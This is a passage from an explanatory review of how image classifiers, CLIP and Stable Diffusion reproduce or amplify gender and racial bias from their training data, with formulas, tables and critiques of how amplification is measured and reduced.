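To remedy this, Leino and colleagues removed weak features, keeping only the most influential ones in each direction. They chose how many to keep so as to minimise bias without reducing accuracy on the training data. For a network that predicted whether annotators had called a celebrity "attractive", this reduced the bias from 7.7 points to 0.2 and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. At least some amplification in photographs of faces is therefore avoidable.

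### Differences in error between groups

Some researchers use "amplification" to mean a widening gap in accuracy rather than a strengthened correlation. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, combined an easy distinction from CIFAR-100 (flowers versus aquatic mammals) with a hard one (medium-sized mammals versus carnivores) in a single two-label task. The easy and hard groups had the same number of pictures and the same mix of labels. The gap in test accuracy between the groups was larger when one network learned both than when a separate network learned each. The gap peaked after a few training steps and never closed, even though the network eventually classified every training picture correctly.

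Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, developed a mathematical theory of this gap. Their measure is

ADD = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|

R₁ and R₂ are the expected test errors for the two groups, f is a model trained on both, and f₁ and f₂ are models trained on one group each. If the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14, a gap of 0.04, and the joint model has errors of 0.09 and 0.17, a gap of 0.08, then ADD is 0.08 / 0.04 = 2. Any value above 1 counts as amplification.

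The theory assumes that each group's features follow a bell curve and that its labels are a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The weights, the noise and the spread of the features can differ between groups. The model is ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights. Randomly compressing the features first imitates a neural network of adjustable size, but without a real network's non-linear steps. The main result is a formula for each group's error when the numbers of examples, features and parameters are all very large. This error is the sum of the error from failing to match the group's true pattern and the error from noise in the labels.

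According to this formula, a joint model can widen the gap even when the groups are equally large and group and label are uncorrelated. If there are more features than examples, amplification peaks when the model has about as many parameters as there are examples, and it remains in larger models. In simulations with somewhat fewer features than examples, longer training increased amplification in large models and reduced it in small ones.

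The formula closely matched simulated data. Subramonian and colleagues also tested it on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random, with 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green ones deliberately wrong. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates, but a network trained on both colours performed almost equally well on each because the cleaner red labels helped it classify the green digits. The theory had predicted this result, but the result shows bias being reduced, so it is weaker evidence for the predictions about amplification.

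The theory does not match the experiments on early training. It predicts an ADD of about 1 after short training, but Bell and Sagun found the widest gap at that stage. Subramonian and colleagues represent longer training as a weaker penalty on large weights, which is only an approximation, and a linear model may not capture the early preference for simple patterns.

### Pruned and compressed models

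Developers often shrink a trained network before using it, and pruning does this by setting many of its weights to zero. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) pruned networks that predicted 40 attributes of celebrity faces in CelebA. They measured how much the share of men, young people or other groups among faces with each attribute rose or fell from the true labels to the predictions.

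Amplification changed little until they had removed about 90% of the weights, rose slightly between 90% and 95%, and then rose more steeply. Accuracy gave no warning:

| Average over attributes | Unpruned | 99.5% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90.4 | 91.1 |
| Predictions of the rarer value, relative to its true frequency | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Calibration error | 0.054 | 0.013 |
| How well other predictions explain each one (R²) | 0.31 | 0.36 |

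Iofinova and colleagues think the pruned network has less room to represent attributes separately, so its predictions depend more on each other. The network's calibration error fell while amplification rose, which is further evidence against overconfidence as a general cause.

Pruning had little effect on networks trained to predict only one attribute, but these already amplified bias strongly before pruning. For "big nose", the score relating to men was 0.11 in a single-attribute network and 0.03 in the network trained on all 40. Learning several attributes together seems to encourage features that depend less on group membership, and extreme pruning removes this advantage.

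Adjusting the threshold for each attribute, as Wang and Russakovsky did for gender on COCO, almost eliminated amplification in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed. For the most heavily pruned network, average amplification fell by 23% when human labels replaced the 5% of predictions that the original network was least certain about.

Results for other kinds of compression are mixed, and a review in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) calls the effect on bias an open question. In *FairQuant*, Woergaard and Selvan (2026) used fewer bits to store each weight in networks that diagnose skin conditions. Eight bits did almost no harm, but with four, the accuracy gap between patient groups defined by recorded sex grew from 0.8 to 5.7 points in one network, even though its average accuracy stayed at about 81%. A wider accuracy gap doesn't show that the network strengthened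 a correlation. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and Mohammadshahi (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found that smoothing the larger model's outputs more strongly made the small one fairer on CelebA.

### Choosing settings for photographs of people

Hall and colleagues advise developers to measure amplification as well as accuracy when choosing a network's size, weight decay and training length. A developer could train several versions, discard those that are too inaccurate, and pick the one that amplifies least on held-out pictures. This requires group labels for those pictures, which developers may not have or want to collect. Developers also have to check the final version, after any pruning.

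No single training length is best. Stopping early risks amplification when the group is easier to recognise than the label, but training for longer can increase amplification in a large network. The weight-decay values from CIFAR-100 do not indicate the right values for another dataset.

Inverted colours differ from gender or race because they affect the whole picture, they define only two groups, and the researchers assigned them at random within each label. In photographs, signs of gender can be faint or hidden, and they come with differences in clothing, setting and camera angle. The mechanism is therefore more likely to carry over than the size of the effect. In CelebA, for example, the standard crop often cuts off the necktie that the network is supposed to detect but leaves the face visible. "Wearing a necktie" was among the attributes with the most amplification in the unpruned network,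 measured in relation to age.

Real photographs also provide evidence that balancing the groups is not enough. Bell and Sagun studied networks that estimated age from faces or recognised objects in people's homes. The accuracy gaps between racial groups in the first task, and between household income groups in the second, were larger than training on each group separately would predict. These results support the concern about uneven errors, but they do not show whether the correlations in Hall and colleagues' experiment would behave the same way with real groups.

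## CLIP and the people in LAION-400M

Hall and colleagues knew the exact correlation in their training pictures because they had created it. Researchers had no such figures for the web collections behind CLIP and Stable Diffusion because the people in them were not labelled. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) inferred gender from the pronouns in captions for part of LAION-400M. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people visible in pictures across the whole dataset. They then tested how well the dataset's gender ratios predict the associations in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

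### Labelling 200 million people

LAION-400M is a list of captions and web addresses, so pictures drop out as sites change. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy from September 2022 that still had 90.7% of the original pairs. They labelled perceived gender in five steps:

1. An object detector, YOLO11, drew a box around every person it found.
2. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels stop matching human ones reliably below that size. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures.
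3. Three vision-language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear.
4. The researchers picked 25,000 boxes for each answer, nearly all of them boxes that had received the same label from three models, and trained a smaller classifier on most of these.
5. The classifier labelled all 199.9 million boxes.

For perceived race, they used seven groups: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. To find enough examples, they searched the captions for country names and words such as "Arab" or "Hispanic", and took a million boxes per group. They kept a box only if all three models assigned it to the group that the caption suggested. This was true of 33.5% of the candidates for Black and 2.7% of those for Latino.

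### How reliable the labels are

The gender classifier labelled 97.2% of its test boxes correctly. But these boxes came from the same selected pool, and the three models had given matching labels to only about 73% of the 3 million boxes, so the test left out most of the hard cases. On two other datasets with human labels, accuracy was 95% and 90%. Two people also labelled 648 boxes. They never chose the opposite gender from the classifier, but they sometimes answered "unclear" where most of the person was hidden and the classifier had assigned a gender from clothing.

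Race is much less certain. The classifier scored 87.4% on its own selected pool, but the comparison with people is more informative. Girrbach and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of pictures that get the same label twice, and c is the share expected by chance. Average agreement between the classifier and a person was 0.638, about the same as the 0.654 between the two people. If the seven groups and "unclear" were equally common, 0.654 would mean that the two people gave different labels to about 30% of the pictures. They mostly disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East or Southeast Asian.

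These errors matter more because they are systematic. The classifier marks White people as "unclear" more often than people in other groups, so the true share of White people is probably higher than the audit's figure. It also learned from pictures whose captions name particular countries, so it may partly recognise a group by clothing or setting.

The choice of labelling model can also change the result. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million web addresses from the larger LAION-5B dataset, of which fewer than half still worked, and found 79,902 usable faces. FairFace, a common face classifier, labelled 57 to 61% of them male, while DeepFace, another common classifier, labelled more than 70% male. This gap is much larger than the sampling error of about half a percentage point, although the makers of both tools report at least 94% accuracy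 for gender on their own test pictures. Their results also differed on whether Black women were over- or under-represented. Both tools labelled most of the faces male, and in both sets of results women were over-represented among younger adults and men among older ones.

### Who appears, and beside which words

In LAION-400M, about 42% of the boxes around people show men and 35% show women. The rest are mixed or unclear. Excluding those, men make up about 55% of the boxes. Only 17% of the pictures show both men and women. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label. White people appear in about 28% of all boxes, which is over half of the boxes with a race label and four times the share of Black people, the next largest group.

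Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "arrest". They compared each group's share of the pictures with matching captions to its share of the whole dataset. A group that made up 10% of the dataset and 15% of the matching pictures would score +50%.

| Perceived group | Change beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
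| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People perceived as Middle Eastern therefore appear beside crime words about three times as often as expected from their share of the dataset. Because the group is small, a modest number of pictures can change this ratio a lot. If the classifier does rely on setting, news photographs from wars in the Middle East could inflate the ratio further.

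A crime word in a caption also doesn't mean that the caption accuses the person in the picture, who might be a victim, a police officer or a lawyer. The list includes "prosecution" and "warrant". It also includes "assault" and "battery", which match captions about assault rifles and phone batteries. But CLIP learns from whatever picture and caption appear together, so even an innocent pairing can teach it the association.

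The captions also differed in tone. Excluding neutral captions, an automatic sentiment score was negative for 33% of captions of men and 21% of captions of women. For people perceived as Middle Eastern, the figure was 40%.

### Predicting the models from the data

To compare the dataset with the models, Girrbach and colleagues used words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". They kept only words that appear at least 100 times in the captions, which left 2,261 from one list and 356 from the list in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. They measured the dataset's bias for each word as the share of pictures showing women, counting only pictures that show only women or only men.

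CLIP doesn't produce a share of women, so they measured how much closer it places the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men:

d(c) = [mean cos(x, c) over F − mean cos(y, c) over M] / standard deviation of cos(w, c) over F and M

F is a set of pictures of women, M is a set of pictures of men, and *c* is the word. The cosine similarity, cos, is high when CLIP places a picture and a text close together. If "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.24 to the women's pictures and 0.22 to the men's, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then d is 1. A negative d means the word is closer to the men's pictures.

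For each of 3,710 words, they generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 100 with version 1.4, or 742,000 in total. They used only pictures showing exactly one person whose gender a vision-language model could label, with up to 500 attempts per word to get them. They calculated the share of women in these pictures.

The next step was to fit a straight line that predicts the model's bias from the dataset's. The quality of the fit is

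R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where *y* is the model's bias for a word, ŷ is the line's prediction and ȳ is the average over all words. With the longer word list, R² for one CLIP model was 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other collections. The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models, though the fit was worse with the shorter list, which has more general words. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. The usual summary is that gender ratios in the data explain 60–70% of the variation in gender bias.

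This is strong evidence that the words most associated with women in the data are also most associated with women in the models, but weaker evidence that LAION-400M caused those associations. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from LAION-5B and processes prompts with a separately trained text encoder. Another web collection with similar stereotypes might predict its output almost as well. Girrbach and colleagues also tried the test for race, but found too few pictures of people who weren't White to get a clear result.

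### Why explained variance is not amplification

R² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever the line's slope. It therefore can't show whether a model amplifies bias, as three invented cases make clear. The last column uses the formula from Seshadri and colleagues, averaged over the words:

| Women in the data (%) | Women in the outputs (%) | R² | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
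| 30, 50, 70 | 10, 50, 90 | 1 | 13.3 |
| 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 | 1 | −6.7 |
| 40, 40, 60, 60 | 30, 50, 50, 70 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first case, every output lies exactly on the line "twice the data minus 50", so the data explain all of the variation, but the model still amplifies by 20 points at each end. In the second case, the fit is also perfect, but the model weakens both correlations. In the third, the data leave half the variation unexplained, but the increases and decreases cancel out, so average amplification is zero.

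The unexplained 30–40% is therefore not the amplified part of the bias. Girrbach and colleagues attribute it to indirect or non-linear effects of the data, or to amplification by the model. Indirect effects can occur when a word seldom appears with people but often appears with another word that has a strong gender association. Fitting curves instead of straight lines improved the fit by only one to three points. Measurement error must account for some of the rest, because with 100 generated pictures, chance alone typically shifts a share near 50% by about five points. If the model does amplify bias, much of the amplification could be in the explained part, where it would appear as a steeper line.

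The test can't measure amplification in CLIP, because the dataset's bias is a percentage and the model's is a number of standard deviations, d. For example, we can't tell whether a d of 1 is more or less biased than a share of 70% women. For Stable Diffusion, both are shares of women, so they can be compared directly, although prompts and training captions often describe people differently, which complicates the comparison.

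### Do larger datasets make bias worse?

LAION-2B, the English part of LAION's later dataset, has about five times as many pairs as LAION-400M. The OpenCLIP project released versions of CLIP trained on each, which let outsiders compare the models. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 of them on 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts with neutral expressions. The models had to choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels, including "criminal", "thief" and "gorilla", which came from a test in OpenAI's original CLIP paper.

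With the larger dataset, the probability of "criminal" in the larger model, ViT-L, rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller ViT-B models, it fell by 20% and 47%, respectively. An earlier paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), had reported only increases in the average score for "criminal", from 0.22 to 0.65 for Black men and from 0.22 to 0.45 for Black women. The Mozilla Foundation's (2024) headline announcing the newer study also left out the smaller models, stating that larger datasets make the label more likely for people of colour.

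The result for larger models rests on very little. Of the 14 models, only three were ViT-L, and only one of those was trained on LAION-2B. The number of training passes and the batch size may also have differed, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. They add that changing the labels, the wording or the choice of models could easily reverse the findings. One reason is how the test turns similarities into probabilities:

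p_j = exp(100 × c_j) / Σ_k exp(100 × c_k)

Here c_j is the picture's similarity to label *j*. If a portrait has a similarity of 0.25 to "criminal" and 0.23 to "human being", the first label gets 7.4 times the probability of the second. A slight change in wording can therefore change the answer. The test also had only one inoffensive label. Birhane and colleagues reply that they used the standard wording and code with very simple pictures, and still got disturbing results. That is a fair criticism of the models, but it doesn't establish what effect the extra data had.

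Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared the same kinds of models on two other picture collections, FairFace and PATA. They used a relative gap between groups, which they call skew. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is 12/8 − 1 = 0.5. Their skew scores for crime labels changed as follows when the training data grew from 400 million pairs to 2 billion:

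| Model | Test pictures | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (ViT-B/32) | FairFace | 1.64 → 1.30 | 0.45 → 1.07 |
| Smaller (ViT-B/32) | PATA | 0.69 → 1.34 | 1.86 → 1.98 |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | FairFace | 2.76 → 4.02 | 2.18 → 2.65 |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | PATA | 2.18 → 4.64 | 3.10 → 1.24 |

Al Sahili and colleagues report 24 bias scores, counting the two other types of stereotype they tested. With more data, 14 rose and 10 fell, which doesn't support their conclusion that more data made every measure of bias worse. Racial skew on crime labels did rise for the larger model on both collections, which fits the ViT-L result. But the share of all pictures with a crime label stayed at 3% on FairFace and fell from 8% to 7% on PATA. With so few crime labels, a handful of pictures in one group can change the skew considerably.

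The source of the data made a larger difference in some comparisons. On FairFace, gender skew on crime labels was 0.23 for OpenAI's large CLIP, trained on 400 million undisclosed pairs, and 2.18 for the same type of model trained on LAION-400M. The LAION-400M model also had the higher skew on PATA, but for the small model on FairFace, OpenAI's version had the higher skew.

Other studies of scale reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups but didn't weaken the association between gender and occupation or the models' general preference for "male" over "female". *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared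 194 models and also found that the size and quality of the training data were related to accuracy on the worst-served group. Model size correlated strongly with ordinary accuracy (rank correlation 0.68) but almost not at all with performance on a test with several misleading clues at once (0.05).

These results are compatible because more data gives a model more examples of rare groups, which helps it recognise them, but also more examples of the same stereotypes. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that CLIP models trained on larger datasets reproduced subtler human biases in judging people's character from their faces. Filtering the data also matters. The models in *DataComp* (2023), trained on filtered web data with blurred faces, labelled at most 0.1% of faces in any group as non-human,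 but still misclassified about a fifth of Black men in FairFace as women.

These comparisons don't show whether larger datasets increase amplification, because they don't measure how often the same associations appear in the training data. If crime words appeared with Black men more often in LAION-2B than in LAION-400M, a model could become more biased by copying its data more faithfully. In the controlled experiments on small images, more data eventually reduced amplification.

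### Rebalancing the training data

Training new models on altered data tests cause more directly than comparing finished models. For *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP-style models this way, most of them on a billion image-text pairs. They distinguished representation bias, a general preference for one group, from association bias, a link between a group and an occupation.

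Their method, called M4, gives every training example a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of staying in the dataset. It looks for weights that bring two averages close to zero:

E[q × (s − π)] ≈ 0 and E[q × (s − π) × y] ≈ 0

For women, *s* is 1 if a woman appears and 0 otherwise, π is the target share, and *y* is 1 if the example has a given occupation. The first condition balances the whole dataset and the second balances each occupation. Suppose there are 80 male and 20 female pilots, and the target is 50%. Keeping all the women and giving each man a weight of 0.25 leaves about 20 of each. Across the whole dataset, M4 removed only about 10% of the examples.

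Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias, but its timing affected them differently. A model's general preference for men or women depended mostly on the last data it was trained on, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Its associations between gender and occupations changed gradually with the share of training that used balanced data, whether that came first or last. A short round of extra training on balanced data can therefore correct the general preference but reduces occupational stereotypes much less.

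The researchers also tried to remove indirect clues. A model might link pilots to men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere. So they also balanced gender against objects such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced the general preference but left the occupational associations worse than balancing occupations alone did, probably because the method couldn't satisfy all the conditions at once.

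In a larger test, they trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on 10 billion examples from better-filtered data. They showed it one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the gap between how often it chose the man and the woman, in percentage points, for the occupation with the largest gap:

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
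|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. Balancing reduced the largest gaps by 12 to 28%, so most of the bias for those occupations remained. Since M4 aimed to remove the direct correlation between gender and occupation, the remaining bias probably comes from indirect clues and from errors in the automatic labels M4 relied on. This resembles the result for balanced COCO, where models still revealed gender after researchers had evened out every label.

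Balancing didn't noticeably affect how well the models could tell men from women. In the earlier tests, it improved image classification but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced this to the removal of pictures of people, which are rare in standard classification tests but common in COCO. With SigLIP and the better-filtered data, both improved slightly. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO pictures whose caption appeared among the top five results rose from 86.0% to 87.1%.

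Debiased models still need testing in the languages people use. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) audited four multilingual models related to CLIP in ten languages. One of the models was SigLIP-2, a debiased successor to SigLIP. Multilingual training didn't remove the bias from any of the four.

Developers who can't retrain CLIP can change how it processes text. *Data Matters Most* tested one such method, Bias Prompts, which removes the directions that separate words such as "male" and "female" from the numbers representing a text. On FairFace, it reduced the gender skew in crime labels from 1.19 to 0.11 for OpenAI's small CLIP, but raised it from 0.23 to 1.09 for the large one. The small model's improvement is misleading because the share of faces with a crime label rose from 8% to 28%, and a relative gap can shrink just because a label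 becomes more common. If a model labels 5% of women and 11% of men as criminals, the skew is 1.2. If it labels 25% and 31%, the skew is 0.24, although the difference is still six percentage points and far more people have the label.

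## Stable Diffusion compared with its training captions

To measure how much Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender ratios in its training data, Seshadri and colleagues counted women in generated pictures and in training images for the same occupations. This exaggeration can't be determined from the linear fit that Girrbach and colleagues found between LAION-400M and Stable Diffusion. Amplification averaged 12.57 percentage points in Seshadri and colleagues' first comparison, but fell by about two-thirds when they used only training images whose captions resembled the prompts.

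### 62 occupations and four prompts

In the training data, the occupations ranged from mostly male, such as engineer, to mostly female, such as receptionist. The researchers used four prompts for each occupation, which for engineer were "a photo of the face of an engineer", "a portrait photo of an engineer", "a photo of an engineer smiling" and "a photo of an engineer at work". They generated 500 pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 124,000 in all, and repeated this with version 1.5.

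Both versions were trained on the 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs in LAION-5B. The team searched the captions for each occupation with WIMBD, a tool for exploring very large text collections, and took a random sample of 500 images per occupation. They kept only pictures with a single face and used CLIP to label the person's gender. Seven people also labelled 200 of the training and generated images, and CLIP's labels matched the majority's on 98% of them.

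The amplification score, A, is the one defined earlier: how far the generated pictures are from an even split, minus how far the training images are. In the paper's main example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated ones:

A = |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points

The 25% combines two kinds of caption. Women make up 40% of the engineers when the caption states the person's gender and 10% when it doesn't. The prompts don't state a gender either, so the captions without one are the closer match, and using them makes the amplification 40 − 40 = 0.

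This resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears within each subgroup. A generator could match the training data perfectly for both kinds of caption and still appear to amplify bias by 15 points, because all the prompts are of one kind. Smith and colleagues use the drop from 25% to 10% as their example of amplification in image generators, although it comes from the unmatched comparison.

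The example explains the logic well but makes the model look less biased than the paper's full tables do. In those tables, women make up 20.6% of the training images of engineers but only 0% to 2.6% of the images version 1.4 generates, depending on the prompt. Version 1.5 reaches 10.6% with the "face" prompt but no more than 1.6% with the others. If the matched training share is 10%, an output share of 1% is still 9 percentage points of amplification.

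### Why captions and prompts differ

In the sample, 59.5% of captions indicated gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. Seshadri and colleagues suspected that caption writers indicate gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions indicated gender for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. Across occupations, the more women there were in the images, the smaller the share of captions with female words (a correlation of −0.458).

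Removing captions that reveal gender therefore removes a larger share of the under-represented gender. Women make up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training images, or 176 in every 1,000. After the removal, about 56 of these women and 577 of the 824 men remain, so the share of women falls to 9%.

Captions also contain details that a short prompt lacks. One describes a "muscular bearded" athlete, which implies a man without using any word on the researchers' list. The name-matching software probably works less well for non-Western names, so the filter will have missed some captions that reveal gender to a human reader.

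An occupation can also mean different things in training captions and in prompts. Training captions with "president" include the presidents of Planned Parenthood, a local business association and a cricket board, as well as a basketball team's president of operations. Given "a photo of the face of a president", Stable Diffusion usually draws a head of state, often an American one. Women make up 19.6% of the presidents in the training sample and 1.4% of those generated with this prompt. Captions with "teacher" likewise include teachers of percussion, art and classical guitar, while the generated pictures mostly show classrooms.

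### Matching the captions more closely

To find comparable training images, Seshadri and colleagues first excluded captions that revealed gender. Separately, they used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, to pick the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. They avoided CLIP because Stable Diffusion uses it to encode prompts, and CLIP's biases could have affected the selection. The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704, and the "president" captions now mostly described heads of state. They then applied both restrictions together.

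The table shows the average amplification for version 1.4, in percentage points:

| Training captions | Face | Portrait | Smiling | At work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 |
| Without gender information | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 |
| Closest to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 |
| Closest, without gender information | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 |

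Version 1.5 followed the same pattern, with averages of 12.07, 7.97, 6.01 and 3.59.

With both restrictions, the remaining amplification was statistically different from zero for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts, but not for "face" and "smiling". Small changes in prompt wording had large effects. Women made up 9.4% of the attorneys version 1.4 generated for the "portrait" prompt and 65.1% for the "at work" prompt, a difference too large to be explained by chance with 500 pictures per prompt.

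In another test, the researchers removed the mismatch altogether by using the original training captions as prompts and generating ten images from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. It was low partly because most of the captions revealed gender, and for those the generated person's gender matched the training image 98.41% of the time. For captions that didn't indicate gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better measure of how the model fills in details missing from the text.

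Both figures were statistically different from zero, but the larger figure of 3.06 for the "smiling" prompt was not. The test considers how much the values vary across occupations as well as their average. When captions served as prompts, the values for most occupations were close to zero, so even a small average could be distinguished from zero. The result for the "smiling" prompt means only that the values varied too much to rule out an average of zero.

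### Occupations that changed sides

These averages leave out every occupation whose majority gender changed between the training images and the outputs. The majority changed for assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor with every prompt in both versions. Women were 65.2% of the supervisors in the training images but at most 18.3% in version 1.4's outputs. Surgeons changed from mostly men to mostly women with three of the four prompts. Women were 30.2% of surgeons in the training images and 82.5% with the "face" prompt. Some of the smaller reversals may be due to chance. Painters, for example, were only 52.6% women in a sample of 500.

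Leaving these occupations out raises the average considerably. By the paper's figures for each occupation, the rule removes 14 of the 62 for the "face" prompt and 16 for the "portrait" prompt. The 2017 co-occurrence measure would keep them and count a reversal as negative amplification. Applied to all 62 occupations in the first, unmatched comparison, that approach gives an average amplification of 1.1 points instead of 10.2 for the "face" prompt, and 5.8 instead of 17.6 for the "portrait" prompt.

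With the "face" prompt, the share of women in the outputs differed from that in the training data by about 16 points per occupation. The average was only 1.1 because movements towards and away from the original skew nearly cancelled out. Version 1.4 exaggerated the skew for most occupations and reversed it for a sizeable minority. The published average covers only the occupations where the skew was not reversed.

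The "portrait" prompt also produced fewer women overall, about 16 percentage points below the training images on average, while the "face" prompt produced almost no overall shift. A shift toward men counts as amplification in mostly male occupations and should count as the opposite in mostly female ones, but an occupation drops out of the average if the shift takes its share of women below 50%. Part of the high score for portraits therefore comes from a general excess of men, as did most of the 2017 COCO result.

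The paper gives figures for each occupation only in the unmatched comparison, so the same check isn't possible for the matched ones. Changing the training captions changes the share of women in the training images and therefore which occupations count as reversed, so the rows of the table above may cover somewhat different sets of occupations.

### The text encoder's hidden training data

Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, so CLIP's training data shaped these pictures as well as LAION-5B. OpenAI has not published the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, and Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the amplification comes from the encoder.

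An encoder can introduce a skew of its own if it places "nurse" much closer to "woman nurse" than to "man nurse". Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, proved a limiting case. Suppose the encodings of two prompts satisfy

‖e(nurse) − e(woman nurse)‖ ≤ ε / (L√T)

where T is the length of the denoising process and L is the most that the model's denoising step can change for a given change in the encoding. The probability of any kind of picture then differs by at most ε between the two prompts. If ε is 0.1 and "woman nurse" always gives a woman, "nurse" must give a woman at least 90% of the time. Kuchlous and colleagues call this degree of closeness an extremely strong requirement, so they also ran an experiment.

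In one experiment, researchers trained a diffusion model from scratch on gender-balanced images for the prompts "nurse", "philosopher" and "person". The text encoder's representations of the prompts were biased, with "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". Most of the generated nurses were women, most of the philosophers were men, and the people were split roughly evenly. The model amplified bias relative to its training images, but the skew came from the encoder. *LightFair* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion's encoder also introduces bias, which the image network then increases. It compares encoded prompts with generated images, so it doesn't show whether the generated images are more skewed than the training images.

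A generator that takes no text avoids both the text encoder and the mismatch with captions. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* compares how often various attributes appear in the training images and in the output of such diffusion models, trained on celebrity faces and fashion photographs. For attributes that are clearly present or absent, the average change was 0.71 percentage points on faces and 0.98 on fashion. For attributes that vary by degree, it was at least 3.25 points on faces and 4.73 on fashion, partly because many pictures lay near the classifier's cut-off, where a slight difference changes the label. A smaller diffusion model produced much larger changes. These are absolute changes, which count weakened skews as well as strengthened ones, but they suggest that a large diffusion model can copy simple proportions closely when there is no prompt to interpret.

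The random sample of captions may also misrepresent Stable Diffusion's training data. Its developers trained it further on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of higher-quality images, and version 1.5 received more of this training than version 1.4. In the Google DeepMind experiments on CLIP-style models, the data used last in training most influenced a model's general preference for men or women. If the same is true of image generators, the aesthetic subset would be a better baseline than LAION-5B as a whole.

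### Two ways to read the result

Seshadri and colleagues conclude on their poster for the study that models match the training data "quite well". A text-to-image model learns which pictures go with which texts. The 25% share of women engineers comes from a mixture of captions, including some that say "female engineer", and no single prompt represents that mixture. Only 10% of the engineers are women in images whose captions use the plain word "engineer", so a model that showed 25% women for that word would fit those captions worse. On this reading, most of the apparent amplification comes from how people write captions, and changing the training algorithm would do little to reduce it.

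Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the captions to resemble what users type, which might help. If every engineer's caption said only "an engineer", a model that fitted the data would show 25% women, so it would still reproduce the imbalance in the photographs.

But people do type short prompts, and when someone asks for an engineer, only 10% of the images show women, compared with 25% of the model's training images of engineers. That person cannot see the captions behind this difference. The matched baseline is low because it excludes the many pictures of women whose captions identify them as women. An auditor who uses only this baseline therefore accepts the habit of marking women as exceptions as part of the correct result. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) tested Stable Diffusion with captions from another web collection and found that neutral ones, with words such as "person",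 tended to produce White men.

The disagreement is mainly about the baseline, and the right one depends on the audit's purpose. As an estimate of how much training itself strengthens correlations, 12.57 points is far too high. The matched figures of 4.35 and 2.05 are better, though even these may include effects of the encoder or sampler settings. The unmatched comparison is more relevant for judging what users receive, but its average should include occupations whose skew reversed between the training data and the generated images, such as supervisor. Those images also misrepresent the training data, even though they don't exaggerate its skew.

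### Newer open models

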